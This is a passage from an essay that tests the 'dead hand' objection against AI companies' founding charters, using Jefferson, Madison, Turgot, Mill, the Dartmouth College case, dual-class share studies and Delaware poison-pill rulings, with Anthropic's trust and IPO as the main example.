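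Expiry can defeat a majority too. If the holders of 55 votes want to keep the clause but a fifth of those votes are not cast, renewal gets only 44 votes and the clause lapses against the wishes of most owners. Managers who want to be rid of it need only let the expiry date pass. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of 4 February 1790, Madison agreed that the obstacles to legislation make the power to repeal a law a weaker protection against oppression than "an opportunity of rejecting" it. But he pointed out that the same obstacles could prevent a timely renewal and leave no law at all.

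Which default is safer depends on which mistake does more harm. If outside tests of new models catch dangerous ones, losing the tests through inattention could be much worse than keeping them too long. If the tests catch nothing, the firm keeps paying for them because nobody can organise a repeal.

### Madison's reply

Madison called Jefferson's idea "a great one" but doubted that it was compatible with "the course of human affairs". His most original objection was that the living may have a natural title to the earth, but only to the earth in its natural state. If they benefit from improvements made by the dead, they take on an obligation that they can meet only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to those improvements. Madison also argued that some debts benefit people not yet born. Debts incurred to repel a conquest benefit the living and the unborn alike, and he suggested that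 the existing debt of the United States was mainly for the benefit of posterity. Nineteen years might not be long enough to repay either.

People still use this argument. In the Federalist Society's short video *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the law professor Ilan Wurman counts the American constitution among the improvements and draws on Madison to explain how it binds people today. The argument fits a company even better than a country. Thomas Paine, as the Constitutional Law Foundation notes, held that the owner of cultivated land owned only the value of the improvement and owed the community rent for the land itself. An AI firm has very little land, and people had to build nearly everything its later owners receive.

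But people can owe the dead something without owing them obedience. If a neighbour paints my fence without asking, I may owe him thanks or perhaps the price of the paint, but he doesn't get to choose the colour for ever. Founders have usually been rewarded already in shares and salaries, and investors and employees usually helped build the firm too. Madison also held that the burdens on the living must not exceed what the dead advanced to them. This limit counts against many charters, and he admitted that few of the burdens on nations would meet it. As successors improve the firm, the founders' share of its worth shrinks, and so does their claim to obedience. Madison's account also assumes that the people who bear the burden enjoy the benefit, whereas a safety clause costs the shareholders money and mostly protects the public. The public's safety may be an excellent reason to keep the clause,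 but that reason doesn't depend on a debt to the founders.

Madison's second concern was settled expectations. If ordinary laws lapsed every 19 years, most property rights would lapse with them unless the legislature acted in time. People who wanted to restore the old distribution of property would fight people who wanted a new one. Even the possibility of a lapse would lower the value of property, more so as the date approached. It would also discourage steady work and favour the shrewd and enterprising over everyone else. Madison also thought that frequent revision would deprive a constitution of the respect that comes with age, create factions that might not otherwise exist, and risk an interval with no government.

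These are good reasons against letting everything expire at once. They are weaker against an expiry date for a single clause, especially if the renewal vote is held well before that date and the rest of the charter stays in force. Jefferson wanted the new copyright and patent law to grant exclusive rights for 19 years instead of 14, and a publisher can plan around a right whose end he knows in advance. But Madison's remark about the approaching date still has some force for charters. Managers who expect a safety clause to lapse in two years may stop hiring the people who carry out the tests, so the clause could lose much of its effect well before the vote. Investors may buy shares in the hope of a faster, more profitable company, and both groups would then have a stake in voting against renewal.

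Madison replied that people can assent to established laws tacitly, and that others may infer this assent where no "positive dissent" appears. He argued that even majority rule depends on tacit assent, because a minority's duty to obey the majority comes from an agreement rather than from nature, and strictly speaking that agreement needs everyone's consent. If silence could never count as consent, people who came of age would have no duty to obey the majority until they had expressly accepted its right to decide, or until every law had been passed again unanimously. This is a strong reply to Jefferson, whose scheme leaves newcomers under existing laws for up to 19 years and can only justify this by something like tacit assent. Madison's argument also helps defenders of supermajorities, because if majority rule is itself a convention, a society may agree to require "a greater proportion".

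Silence is stronger evidence of assent when people could easily have objected and got their way. Suppose a charter clause has survived for twenty years. If more than half of all votes could have repealed it at any time, its survival shows that repeal never won that many votes. If repeal took 75%, survival shows only that repeal always fell short of that, and most of the owners may have hated the clause throughout. Many would have kept quiet because they saw no point in organising a campaign that was bound to fail, and an outsider could not tell them from contented owners. Madison's test allows assent to be inferred only where there is no positive dissent, so if 70% vote for repeal and lose, nobody can use it to infer that the majority assents to the clause. He could answer that they still assent to the voting rule, but they inherited that rule too, and changing it may take just as many votes.

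Madison knew that tacit assent could be abused. He wrote of the "dangerous operation of this doctrine" and hoped that wise plans of government would remedy it, which he thought easier than remedying the effects of periodic expiry. For a charter, that would mean making dissent cheap and visible, for instance by putting the clause to a regular vote whose result everyone can see. Nor did he throw out Jefferson's principle altogether. He said it would give him "singular pleasure" to see the United States adopt it as a curb on a generation that might otherwise burden its successors unjustly, though he had little hope of this. So he gave founders reasons to think twice about what they impose, as well as giving successors reasons to put up with it. (Whether someone who buys a share has done more than stay silent is a separate matter.)

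### Rules that let the living decide

When Jefferson complained that "the people cannot assemble themselves", he also pointed to a difficulty in his own proposal. Once the old constitution lapsed, somebody would have to call the people together, decide who could vote and count the result, but without inherited rules nobody would have the authority to do this.

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked why a constitutional framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people now, and why a minority should be able to block amendments. According to Kis, Holmes answered that a population needs rules before it can decide anything, and that it can't settle any question of substance if the procedure is always open to challenge, because the losers of each vote would demand a different one. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore enable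 later generations to cooperate.

In a later paper, *Can Constitutions Think?*, Holmes compares this with military drill, which turns a crowd into an army. He also points to the rules of royal succession, which prevented a king from choosing his own heir but which people kept because they helped to avoid bloodshed when he died. So an inherited rule can take away one person's choice and still leave everyone better able to act.

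Jeremy Waldron thinks Holmes's argument proves less than it seems to. Kis reports that Waldron distinguishes "procedural pre-decision" from real precommitment. A group that settles on a procedure accepts whatever decision it produces, while a precommitment rules out particular decisions in advance. Holmes's argument supports charter terms that settle how successors decide, but not terms that settle what they must decide.

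| Term in a charter | Does the enabling argument support it? |
|---|---|
| How to call a meeting, who may vote and how to count the votes | Yes. Without some such rule the owners cannot act together |
| How to choose the next trustees | Yes, for the same reason as rules of royal succession |
| A 75% vote to amend any part of the charter | Partly. Decisions need some stability, but a lower threshold might provide enough |
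| A 75% vote to remove one safety clause, and a simple majority for other changes | No. The owners can already decide without it |
| A fixed purpose, such as the long-term benefit of humanity | No. It settles in advance part of what successors would otherwise decide |

The distinction is less clear than the table suggests, because people choose a procedure partly for the decisions they expect from it, as Kis does in his defence of precommitment. A clause that lets financially disinterested trustees elect most of the board only sets who votes, but founders write it because they expect such trustees to choose directors who will protect the mission. Holmes's argument explains why a firm needs some settled way of electing directors, but not why it should use this one, so the founders have to defend that choice by its likely results.

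St. John makes a related criticism in *Passions and Constraint*, a review of the 1995 book in which Holmes pursued the argument. Holmes called the relation between constitutional limits and democracy "a paradox, not a contradiction", and St. John thinks his case suffers because Holmes would not admit any necessary tension between them. The tension is clear in charters. A rule about quorums may help successors to act, but a rule that bars changes to the firm's purpose stops them even when 70% of the owners have voted for a change.

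Holmes's later work gives another reason for caution about fixed purposes. He argues that constitutions exist mainly to cope with human error. He says they should separate the power to correct mistakes from the power to make them, because people hate to admit their own, and should allow serious mistakes to be corrected quickly. This supports giving guardians the power to overrule reckless managers. But founders make mistakes too, and if nobody can revise the purpose they set, nobody can correct a mistake in it. Founders who are more confident about what humanity will need in fifty years ought to worry more about this.

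Holmes's argument therefore does little to defend fixed purposes against Jefferson, so any defense must come from Madison's arguments or from the good those purposes do. Jefferson's list of arrangements that the living might undo included lands given in perpetuity to hospitals and colleges, and in 1816 he applied the same reasoning to Dartmouth College. The donors had usually decided what such property was for and could no longer be consulted.

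## The objection applied to endowments and corporations

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, who later became the king's finance minister, made the same attack on private founders in France a generation before Jefferson wrote to Madison. His article on charitable foundations appeared in 1757 in the *Encyclopédie*, the reference work edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert. Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopedic Liberty* (2016) contains an English translation. Turgot used "founding" to mean setting money aside for other people to spend for ever on the founder's purpose, such as a hospital, a college or a convent. He hoped to discourage new foundations and to destroy what "superstitious respect" remained for the old ones.

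### Turgot's case against founders

Turgot suspected many founders of vanity, but his argument also applies to those with the purest motives. They have to predict the effects of their gifts long after they have stopped watching, and he doubted that even the best minds of his day could do this. Homes for "repentant women", for example, made proof of a debauched life a condition of admission. This kept the money from going to anyone else but did nothing about the causes of the problem. Turgot also observed that poverty was most widespread in Spain and parts of Italy, where free relief was most plentiful, and concluded that such relief creates poor people. That evidence is weak, because poverty also attracts charities.

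His argument that foundations decay was more convincing. Someone who enters a hospital ward for the first time feels horror and pity, but the staff see it every day, so they hand out food and medicine mechanically and gossip while the patients groan. The founder has guaranteed their income, so they don't have to earn it. If he appoints inspectors, the inspectors will also grow lazy, or take a share of what the staff steal, and they will need inspecting too.

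A fixed income can also lose its value. Turgot reckoned that a payment of one pound had once been worth twelve ounces of silver but now brought in less than 1/73 of that amount, and that silver bought only a third as much as it had before the discovery of America. Together, these changes cut the payment to less than 1/219 of its original value. A hospital in this position stayed open, but it cut beds while continuing to pay its chaplains.

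Even a foundation that escaped all this would become outdated as needs changed. Leper hospitals still covered Europe, although leprosy had almost disappeared. They survived because some people lived off them, governments hesitated to dismantle such old institutions, and it takes years to notice that an institution has become useless.

An AI firm's charter could fail over time in the same ways. A clause that names a particular safety test may outlast the kind of model the test was suited to. Trustees with secure posts may stop asking hard questions, and so may any second body the founder appoints to watch them. A broad purpose, such as the benefit of humanity, holds up better because later trustees can reinterpret it, but the founder then has less control over its meaning.

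Turgot preferred voluntary associations, which he compared to business partnerships. Subscribers put in money, watch how the managers spend it, and stop paying when the need has passed. He cited Bayeux, whose inhabitants had joined to find work for beggars who could work and alms for those who could not. Turgot called the subscribers shareholders, but they differed from the shareholders of an AI firm in that they had joined to serve the public and expected no profit. They could oversee the managers well because they wanted what the managers were supposed to provide. His article is therefore weak support for giving shareholders control of an AI firm, since shareholders who want a return have less reason to watch over the public's safety.

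Turgot gave the government an "incontestable right" to redirect or abolish existing foundations, and denied that founders could "chain to their capricious wills the generations that had still to be born". *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* (2020) identifies public utility as the sole criterion by which he assessed foundations, although his language sounds like Jefferson's. On that test, a useful hospital may carry on however long its founder has been dead, but a leper hospital in a country without lepers should close even during its founder's lifetime. Successors who rely on Turgot therefore have to show that a clause no longer serves the public, not just that they never agreed to it.

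### Dartmouth College

In 1769 George III granted a charter that made twelve people the trustees of Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire. The trustees chose their own replacements, as Anthropic's trustees now do. The charter named the college's founder, the minister Eleazar Wheelock, as president and let him appoint his successor by will. He appointed his son John, who took over in 1779 but later quarrelled with the trustees. They dismissed John in 1815, shortly before they went to court to defend his father's charter.

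The quarrel became political. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) places it in a longer contest between the Federalists and Jefferson's Republicans over vested rights, meaning rights that someone already holds and that a later law should not take away. The Republicans won power in New Hampshire in 1816. That June the legislature renamed the college Dartmouth University, enlarged the board from 12 trustees to 21, let the state's executive choose the new ones, and created a board of overseers with power over the trustees' most important acts.

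The governor, William Plumer, sent Jefferson a copy of his speech to the legislature, and Jefferson replied enthusiastically on 21 July 1816. He thought it absurd that a nation could not alter an institution established for its own use because the people employed to manage it claimed rights in it. He allowed that such a rule might usefully protect against a king, but not against the nation. He complained that lawyers and priests taught people that earlier generations had owned the earth more freely than the living do and could impose unchangeable laws. He had repeated his maxim that the earth belongs to the living in 1813, in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to John Wayles Eppes*, and was now applying it to a college's charter.

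Jefferson thought the trustees managed the college for the public, so he wanted them to defer to the legislature. At an AI firm, the nearest equivalent would be a legislature overruling the firm's charter. His letter gives much less support to a new chief executive or a majority of shareholders who want to overrule it themselves.

Founders could cite another of Jefferson's letters, written a month before the one to Plumer and printed in the same volume, *The Writings of Thomas Jefferson, Vol. 7 (of 9)* (2017). In it, he told the politician William Crawford that "every society has a right to fix the fundamental principles of its association" and to send people with other plans elsewhere. Jefferson was defending the right of the United States to stop merchants from dragging it into foreign wars. A founder might claim the same right for a company with a mission. Jefferson would presumably reply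 that a society consists of the people now in it, who can set its principles anew.

Dartmouth's old trustees refused to accept the new law and sued William Woodward, the college's secretary and treasurer, who had sided with the state and kept the seal and the records. New Hampshire's highest court ruled against them in 1817 for reasons close to Jefferson's: the college served the public, and the trustees had no private interest in it to lose. The trustees appealed to the United States Supreme Court, where Daniel Webster represented them in March 1818. In *Daniel Webster's Dartmouth College Case Argument before the Supreme Court*, he warned that if every change of party could remake a college, donors would have no assurance about their gifts and good scholars would stay away.

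On 2 February 1819, in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the trustees. It held that the royal charter was a contract that had survived the Revolution, and that New Hampshire had therefore broken the constitutional rule against state laws "impairing the obligation of contracts". Chief Justice Marshall reasoned that donors had promised large contributions if the Crown would create the college, the Crown did so, and "on its faith the property is conveyed". In his view, the donors had received in return the assurance that their money would always serve its object in the way they had prescribed.

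Reliance of this kind is a good reason not to change the terms soon after people have given their money. It seems a weaker reason to protect the terms for ever, since most of those who had relied on the charter in 1769 were probably dead by 1819. The Court extended the same protection to every private corporation, not just colleges, which is why the constitutional historian Levy, in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward 4 Wheaton 518 (1819)*, calls the decision a boon to "corporate capitalism".

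### How states kept the power to amend

Justice Joseph Story agreed with the result but wrote that a legislature that wants to change a charter without the corporation's consent must reserve that power when it grants the charter. Dartmouth's charter contained no such reservation. A Massachusetts court had suggested the same thing in 1806, but the 1819 decision gave legislatures a strong reason to act on it. They added reservations to individual charters and then adopted general ones. In 1828 New York made all future charters subject to alteration, suspension or repeal. Other states put similar rules into their statutes or constitutions, and such reservations became standard. Delaware's corporation law now makes the whole statute, including later amendments, part of every company's certificate of incorporation.

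The reserved power belongs to the state. Shareholders had much less power in the early nineteenth century, because courts often required all of them to consent to a fundamental change in a company's business. Legislatures later passed laws that let majorities make such changes, and relied on their reserved power to apply these laws to existing companies. Some judges resisted, and in 1867 a New Jersey court stopped a railway company from extending its line after one shareholder objected. It held that the state could use the reserved power to change its own bargain with the company, but not to let a majority of shareholders change their bargain with the rest. Majorities eventually prevailed nearly everywhere, so shareholders' power to amend a charter comes from legislators.

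Legislators can also weaken a founder's protections without consulting anyone at the company. Until 2020, Delaware required a two-thirds vote before a public benefit corporation could give up that status. The legislature then lowered the requirement to an ordinary majority, unless the company's certificate set a higher threshold. Founders who had relied on the statute instead of writing the two-thirds threshold into the certificate lost that protection. Courts have put some limits on states' reserved power to change corporate charters, such as refusing to let them confiscate property a company has already acquired, but a founder cannot count on the law staying the same.

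### Mill's time limit

A legislature with a reserved power can use it the day after it grants a charter. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted founders to have more security than that at first. In his 1833 essay on corporation and church property, he argued that a founder's instructions should hold for his lifetime and for as long afterwards as a prudent person could be expected to foresee, but no longer. He was arguing against people who considered even a medieval bequest untouchable. By 1869 he thought he had won that argument, and in "Endowments", which appears in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V* (1967), he worried more about people who wanted to leave founders no freedom at all.

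The school inspector Joshua Fitch had proposed banning gifts for public purposes unless a publicly accountable body controlled the money. Mill replied that improvement requires variety, and that only a trial can show whether an experiment works. He cited a man who had amused the newspapers by leaving money for an animal hospital. Mill thought the hospital would be useful, and that such gifts would never be made if they needed the majority's approval. He suggested that 50 or 100 years of protection would often be enough for a good but unusual practice to become normal. After that, the state could change the gift's purpose or replace it.

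He added a safeguard for each period. During the protected term, the state could depart from the founder's wishes only to prevent "a clear and positive public mischief", and even then it had to stay as close to those wishes as it could. If someone left money for handouts that would demoralise a neighbourhood, the state might spend it on a school for the children there. After the term, any new purpose had to be permanent, so that a government short of money would not be tempted to spend the fund on its current expenses.

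AI founders can't simply claim Mill's 50 years. He tied the term to the period that "individual foresight can reasonably be supposed to cover", which may be very short in a fast-moving field. A clause that prescribes one method of testing might deserve protection for only a few years. But Mill also wanted each experiment to last until the trial was complete, and Anthropic has called its trust an experiment. Because the trust is meant for rare, extreme events, ten quiet years would provide little evidence of whether it works, so its trial would need a long term. Mill offered no rule for choosing between the short term that limited foresight supports and the long one that a slow trial requires.

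### Cy-près

Courts can revise a dead donor's arrangements under the doctrine of cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". It lets a judge redirect a charitable trust when its purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal. The judge must choose a new purpose close to the old one, and traditionally also had to find that the donor had a general wish to do good, beyond the particular scheme that failed. A well-known Massachusetts case of 1867 concerned money that Francis Jackson had left for a campaign against slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery while the case was in progress, so the court let the trustees spend the money on educating freed slaves.

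Courts usually won't change the terms of a gift just because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares for the benefit of people in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. The shares were worth about $10 million at the time and soon brought in more than $250 million. The foundation that administered the gift asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but in 1986 a California court refused because the money could still be spent in Marin.

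Under Mill's scheme, the state could have made that change solely because enough time had passed. Cy-près requires the purpose to fail first, and the judge must then consider what the donor would have wanted. It can therefore remedy obsolete instructions, but it would not satisfy Jefferson, who denied that the donor's wishes had any authority. It would also do little for the successors at an AI firm whose charter names the benefit of humanity as its purpose, because it is hard to imagine so broad a purpose becoming impossible.

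### What carries over to a company

Turgot's doubts about founders' foresight apply to companies at least as strongly as to hospitals. The power to revise a founder's terms is harder to extend to companies, because a public authority held that power in nearly all these cases.

| Arrangement | Who can change the founder's terms | When | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foundation, according to Turgot | The government | When the public interest requires it | Another useful object |
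| An endowment, according to Mill | The state | After a fixed term, or earlier to prevent clear harm | Another permanent purpose |
| A charitable trust under cy-près | A court | When the purpose has failed | A similar charitable purpose |
| A company under a reserved power | The legislature | When it chooses, within limits | Wherever the new law leaves it |
| A company that amends its own charter | Usually the directors and shareholders | When they have the votes | Mostly to the shareholders |

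Suppose a safety clause costs a company $50 million a year. If the shareholders repeal it, they keep the $50 million, and the public bears any extra risk. A government that followed Turgot or Mill and closed a leper hospital had to put the money to another public use. Mill feared that even a government would be tempted to misuse an endowment, and the temptation for shareholders is more direct. They may still be right that the clause is useless, but someone who does not stand to gain from its repeal would be a better judge.

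Owners can also sell their shares, whereas Dartmouth's trustees could not sell their seats and the people of New Hampshire could not sell their interest in the college. A shareholder who dislikes a charter can quickly sell, so it burdens any one person less than an old constitution does. But the charter still binds the buyer, and the members of the public it is meant to protect have no stake they can sell.

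The owners' power to vote makes a larger difference. It lets an ordinary company that has spent years making something nobody wants close the factory and make something else, so the company rarely ends up like a leper hospital. Founders take away some of this ability to adapt when they entrench a clause, let trustees elect the board, or leave the company to a foundation. They do so on purpose, because owners who could vote to remove an obsolete clause could also vote to remove a useful one that costs money. The founders then need some other way to deal with obsolete clauses, such as Mill's fixed term or an outsider with the power to revise them.

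Successors who use this history against a charter also have to decide whether the company exists for the public or is private property. If it exists for the public, as its charter declares, Turgot and Jefferson would let the public's representatives revise it, and the shareholders have no better claim than Dartmouth's trustees had. If it is private property, the shareholders have a stronger claim to control it, but the charter is part of what defines that property. The shareholders could still complain that the founders took away the majority's usual power to change such terms, but that is the familiar objection to founders' privilege rather than the dead-hand objection.

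## Whether buying shares or taking office is consent to the founders' terms

The objection's third premise, that successors have not consented, looks much weaker for a company than for a country. Jefferson's newcomers came of age under laws they had never chosen, but the owners of a listed company bought its shares, or accepted them as pay or a gift, and can sell them. Its directors and managers took posts they could have declined.

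In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), the philosopher David Hume rejected some writers' view that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language has no real choice about leaving. One might as well claim that a man who wakes up aboard a ship accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. A shareholder, by contrast, has a chance to read the terms before buying and can usually sell on any trading day. Buying shares is also a deliberate act, whereas Madison had to infer assent from silence.

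### What a buyer accepts

People who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 could hardly say that the company had hidden its intentions. Its prospectus warned that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", The Straits Times reported. For example, Anthropic had chosen not to develop image and video generators, which it considered commercially attractive, to save its computing power for research and safety. It also said that its public benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* lists further warnings that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders, and that the arrangement makes an unwanted merger or takeover harder.

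Investors still ordered nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. On the first day of trading, chief executive Dario Amodei repeated that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

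Buyers may even have paid less for their shares because of the founders' terms. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if the company were free to pursue profit, and a safety clause lowers this to $90. Someone who buys at $90 loses nothing by the clause, because the price already reflects it. The loss fell on whoever owned the shares when the founders adopted it. If she later helps to repeal the clause, she gains $10 a share that she never paid for. On this view, successors who demand release from a charter are asking to keep the discount they received for accepting its restrictions.

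This argument assumes that the market has priced the clause, which is hard to check. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could cause some investors to discount the stock, but nobody can observe the price of the same company without its charter. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at around $97, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that they later fell below $83. On 3 December they closed at $121.04. The founders' control and the trust's powers did not change in those two weeks, so a discount of a few per cent would be very hard to detect among swings of that size.

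A discount also makes up only for lost money. It does nothing for a shareholder who thinks a clause is harmful, or for a director who has to carry it out.

Directors and managers consent to the founders' terms more clearly than shareholders do, because they accept a duty rather than a risk, and they could usually do something else instead. A referee who thinks the offside rule is foolish still has to apply it, because he agreed to referee the match. Similarly, a chief executive who takes the job knowing that outside testers must examine each model has little ground for ignoring the testers. But she can accept this duty only for herself. If she becomes convinced that the rule endangers the public, her agreement with the company doesn't settle what she owes to people outside it.

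### People who had less choice

Some funds have to buy Anthropic's shares whatever their managers think of its charter. An index fund holds the companies on a published list, usually in proportion to their size. On 3 December 2026 the exchange operator Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join one such list, the Nasdaq-100, on 21 December. More than 200 investment products, together holding over $800 billion, track that index. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German stock-market report, explains that new companies used to wait at least three full months to join, but since May 2026 Nasdaq has admitted very large ones after about 15 trading days. It cites a JPMorgan analyst's estimate that index funds would buy more than $12 billion of the shares. A saver with €10,000 in such a fund would own about €100 of Anthropic whether or not she wanted it.

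This saver is much closer to Hume's passenger. She or her employer chose a fund, and the fund's rules determined which shares it bought. To avoid one company's charter, she would have to give up the whole index. The firms that compile indexes can exclude companies on savers' behalf. S&P Dow Jones Indices stopped adding companies with several classes of shares to the S&P 500 in 2017, then made them eligible again in 2023. Savers had no vote on either decision.

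The saver's consent is therefore weak, but the charter also places very little burden on her. If it lowers the value of the shares by a tenth, she loses about €10, and she has no duties under it. The directors and managers are the ones who have to obey the charter, and they chose their position most freely. The saver's lack of say over a small part of her savings may justify regulating index funds, but it does little to justify releasing a chief executive from rules the executive accepted.

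Employees paid partly in shares chose the job, and skilled AI researchers can usually find another, but employees cannot always sell their shares when they leave. In May 2025, Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. When the company went public, most existing holders had to wait up to 180 days before selling, though The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. An engineer who comes to dislike the charter can resign within a week, but she may have most of her wealth in the company, and so subject to the charter's effects, for much longer.

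Some of Anthropic's investors bought shares before the founders' terms existed. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the trust's special share by amending its charter at the close of its Series C funding round. Under Delaware law a majority of shareholders can approve such an amendment for everybody, including those who voted against it and so didn't consent. Later investors could at least learn the timetable, because Morley and colleagues described in 2023 how the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three.

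They could learn much less about how to undo the arrangement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* identified three public sources on the trust and said they left shareholders' power to overrule it unclear. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He told them it could not. Investors who had to ask this after putting in billions may have signed the documents without clearly understanding what they had agreed to.

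Secrecy weakens consent, but it doesn't always help the case of shareholders who want to escape a charter. Here the unclear terms concerned shareholders' own power to override the trust. A shareholder who discovers she has more power than she thought has no complaint. But an employee who turned down a better-paid job because she believed in the trust might feel the company had misled her.

### How soon newcomers outnumber the authors

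By Jefferson's measure, a charter can expire sooner than a law, because people leave a firm long before they die. Growth shortens the time further by adding new members.

Let *d* be the fraction of the original members who leave each year, and *g* the yearly growth in total membership after the firm has replaced those who left. After *t* years, a fraction (1 − d)^t of the original members remains, while the total has grown to (1 + g)^t times its first size. The original members' share of the total is therefore

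((1 − d) / (1 + g))^t

and it falls to one half after

ln 2 / ln((1 + g) / (1 − d)) years.

From then on, newcomers are the majority. These are illustrations, not estimates for any particular company.

| Original members who leave each year | Net growth each year | Newcomers are the majority after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 20% | 2.4 years |
| 10% | 100% | 0.9 years |
| 0% | 100% | 1 year |

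Jefferson's figure of 18 years and 8 months corresponds to a departure rate of about 3.6% a year in a population that doesn't grow. In a firm that doubles every year, departures hardly matter, because newcomers make up half the firm after twelve months even if nobody leaves.

Anthropic has grown faster than that. It had around 300 employees in December 2023, a few months after it announced the trust, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. By 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to thezvi, who cites the prospectus. Even if none of the 300 had left, they would make up less than 6% of the staff. If a tenth of them had left each year, the figure would be about 4%.

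Applied strictly, Jefferson's rule would have ended the trust within a year, before it had chosen most of the board. The result is odd partly because the rule counts everyone who had no say in a law, whatever their reason for being there. Young citizens come of age under a constitution whether or not they like it, but people who dislike a firm's mission can apply for a job elsewhere, and some who join do so because of the mission. Support for a charter may well rise, then, as its authors become a minority. It could also fall, because a company that has just become worth more than a trillion dollars attracts people who would never have joined it to benefit humanity. The formula can show how quickly the authors' share shrinks, but finding out what the newcomers think would take a survey or a vote.

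The dead-hand objection is also based on the number of people who took part, as Jefferson's argument was, but companies make decisions by shareholder vote. Most people at Anthropic had no part in writing its charter, yet the seven founders still control the general shareholder vote.

### What founders' extra votes do to a share's value

Buyers also need to predict what founders will do with extra votes over many years. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares Anthropic's arrangement with those at Meta and Snap, whose founders hold extra votes. Economists and lawyers have studied many such companies, and the results bear on whether buyers get the discount that is supposed to compensate them.

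The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in "The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock" (2017) that founders' control through extra votes tends to become worse for investors over time. A founder may understand a new business better than anyone else, but markets change and the founder grows older. If he sells shares while keeping his votes, he also bears less of the cost of his mistakes. Investors also can't rely on him to step aside at the right time. If giving up his extra votes would make the company worth $100 million more, a founder who owns 10% of the shares would gain $10 million. He will refuse if being in charge is worth $30 million to him. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that founders' extra votes should end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected with the founder vote to extend them.

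Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, published an analysis in 2018 that fits this argument. His office examined 157 companies that had gone public with unequal voting rights over about fifteen years. Nearly half had given insiders extra votes permanently, and the rest had sunset clauses that would end them. Investors valued the two groups similarly around the time they went public. Seven or more years later, the companies with permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to those with sunset clauses.

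In "The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation" (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American companies that had unequal votes with similar companies that had one vote per share, from 1980 to 2015. They found that the companies with unequal votes were worth more on average when they went public, but that this premium disappeared within about six to nine years and then became a discount.

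Neither study was an experiment, and founders who choose to accept a sunset may run better companies anyway. Few companies in Jackson's sample were old enough to show what happens after seven years, and those that had failed or been sold by then had dropped out. Still, the timing weakens the claim that buyers have already received compensation. If a discount appears only years after the share sale, the first public buyers probably paid too much for shares they meant to keep. People who buy after the price has fallen have a weaker complaint.

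These studies measure what shares are worth to investors, and pursuing a mission may require accepting a lower share price. If Anthropic turns down profitable products for the sake of safety, its shares may be worth less because the charter is working. A lower price could also result from the founders becoming complacent, and the price alone doesn't show which is the cause.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each of Anthropic's founders, roughly an eighth of the company in total at the offer price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge is worrying on Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, since people who control a company should share in its losses, but it would please someone who wants the founders to resist the pull of profit, because they have less to gain from it.

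The evidence gives investors a reason to ask for expiry dates on founders' control, but no comparable study has tested whether founders keep to a public mission better when their control is permanent or when it expires.

### How far one board may bind the next

Directors often have to live with their predecessors' decisions. If one board signs a ten-year lease, the next has to pay the rent. But Delaware's courts have been much less tolerant of directors who try to take away their successors' power to decide.

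Two cases from 1998 concerned a defence against takeovers called a poison pill. A board gives every shareholder except a hostile bidder the right to buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set limit. This makes the takeover prohibitively expensive unless the board cancels the rights. The bidder can respond by asking shareholders to elect new directors who will cancel them.

In 1997 the board of Toll Brothers, a housebuilder, adopted a poison pill that only the directors who had approved it, or successors they approved, could cancel. Lawyers called this a dead-hand pill, although the directors who adopt such pills are alive and have lost, or fear losing, an election. In *Carmody v. Toll Brothers*, Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a shareholder's challenge. It reasoned that some directors may have greater powers than others only if the certificate of incorporation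 grants them, and the company's certificate did not. The court also noted that shareholders who wanted a sale might feel forced to keep the old directors, since nobody else could carry it out.

Quickturn Design Systems chose a milder restriction when another company, Mentor Graphics, tried to buy it. Newly elected directors would have the usual powers, except that for six months they could not cancel the pill to help a bidder who had supported their election. The Delaware Supreme Court struck this down too, in *Quickturn v. Shapiro*. Delaware's statute gives directors the power to manage a company except where the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. Quickturn's board had put the limit in its own plan instead of the certificate, so even a six-month restriction was invalid.

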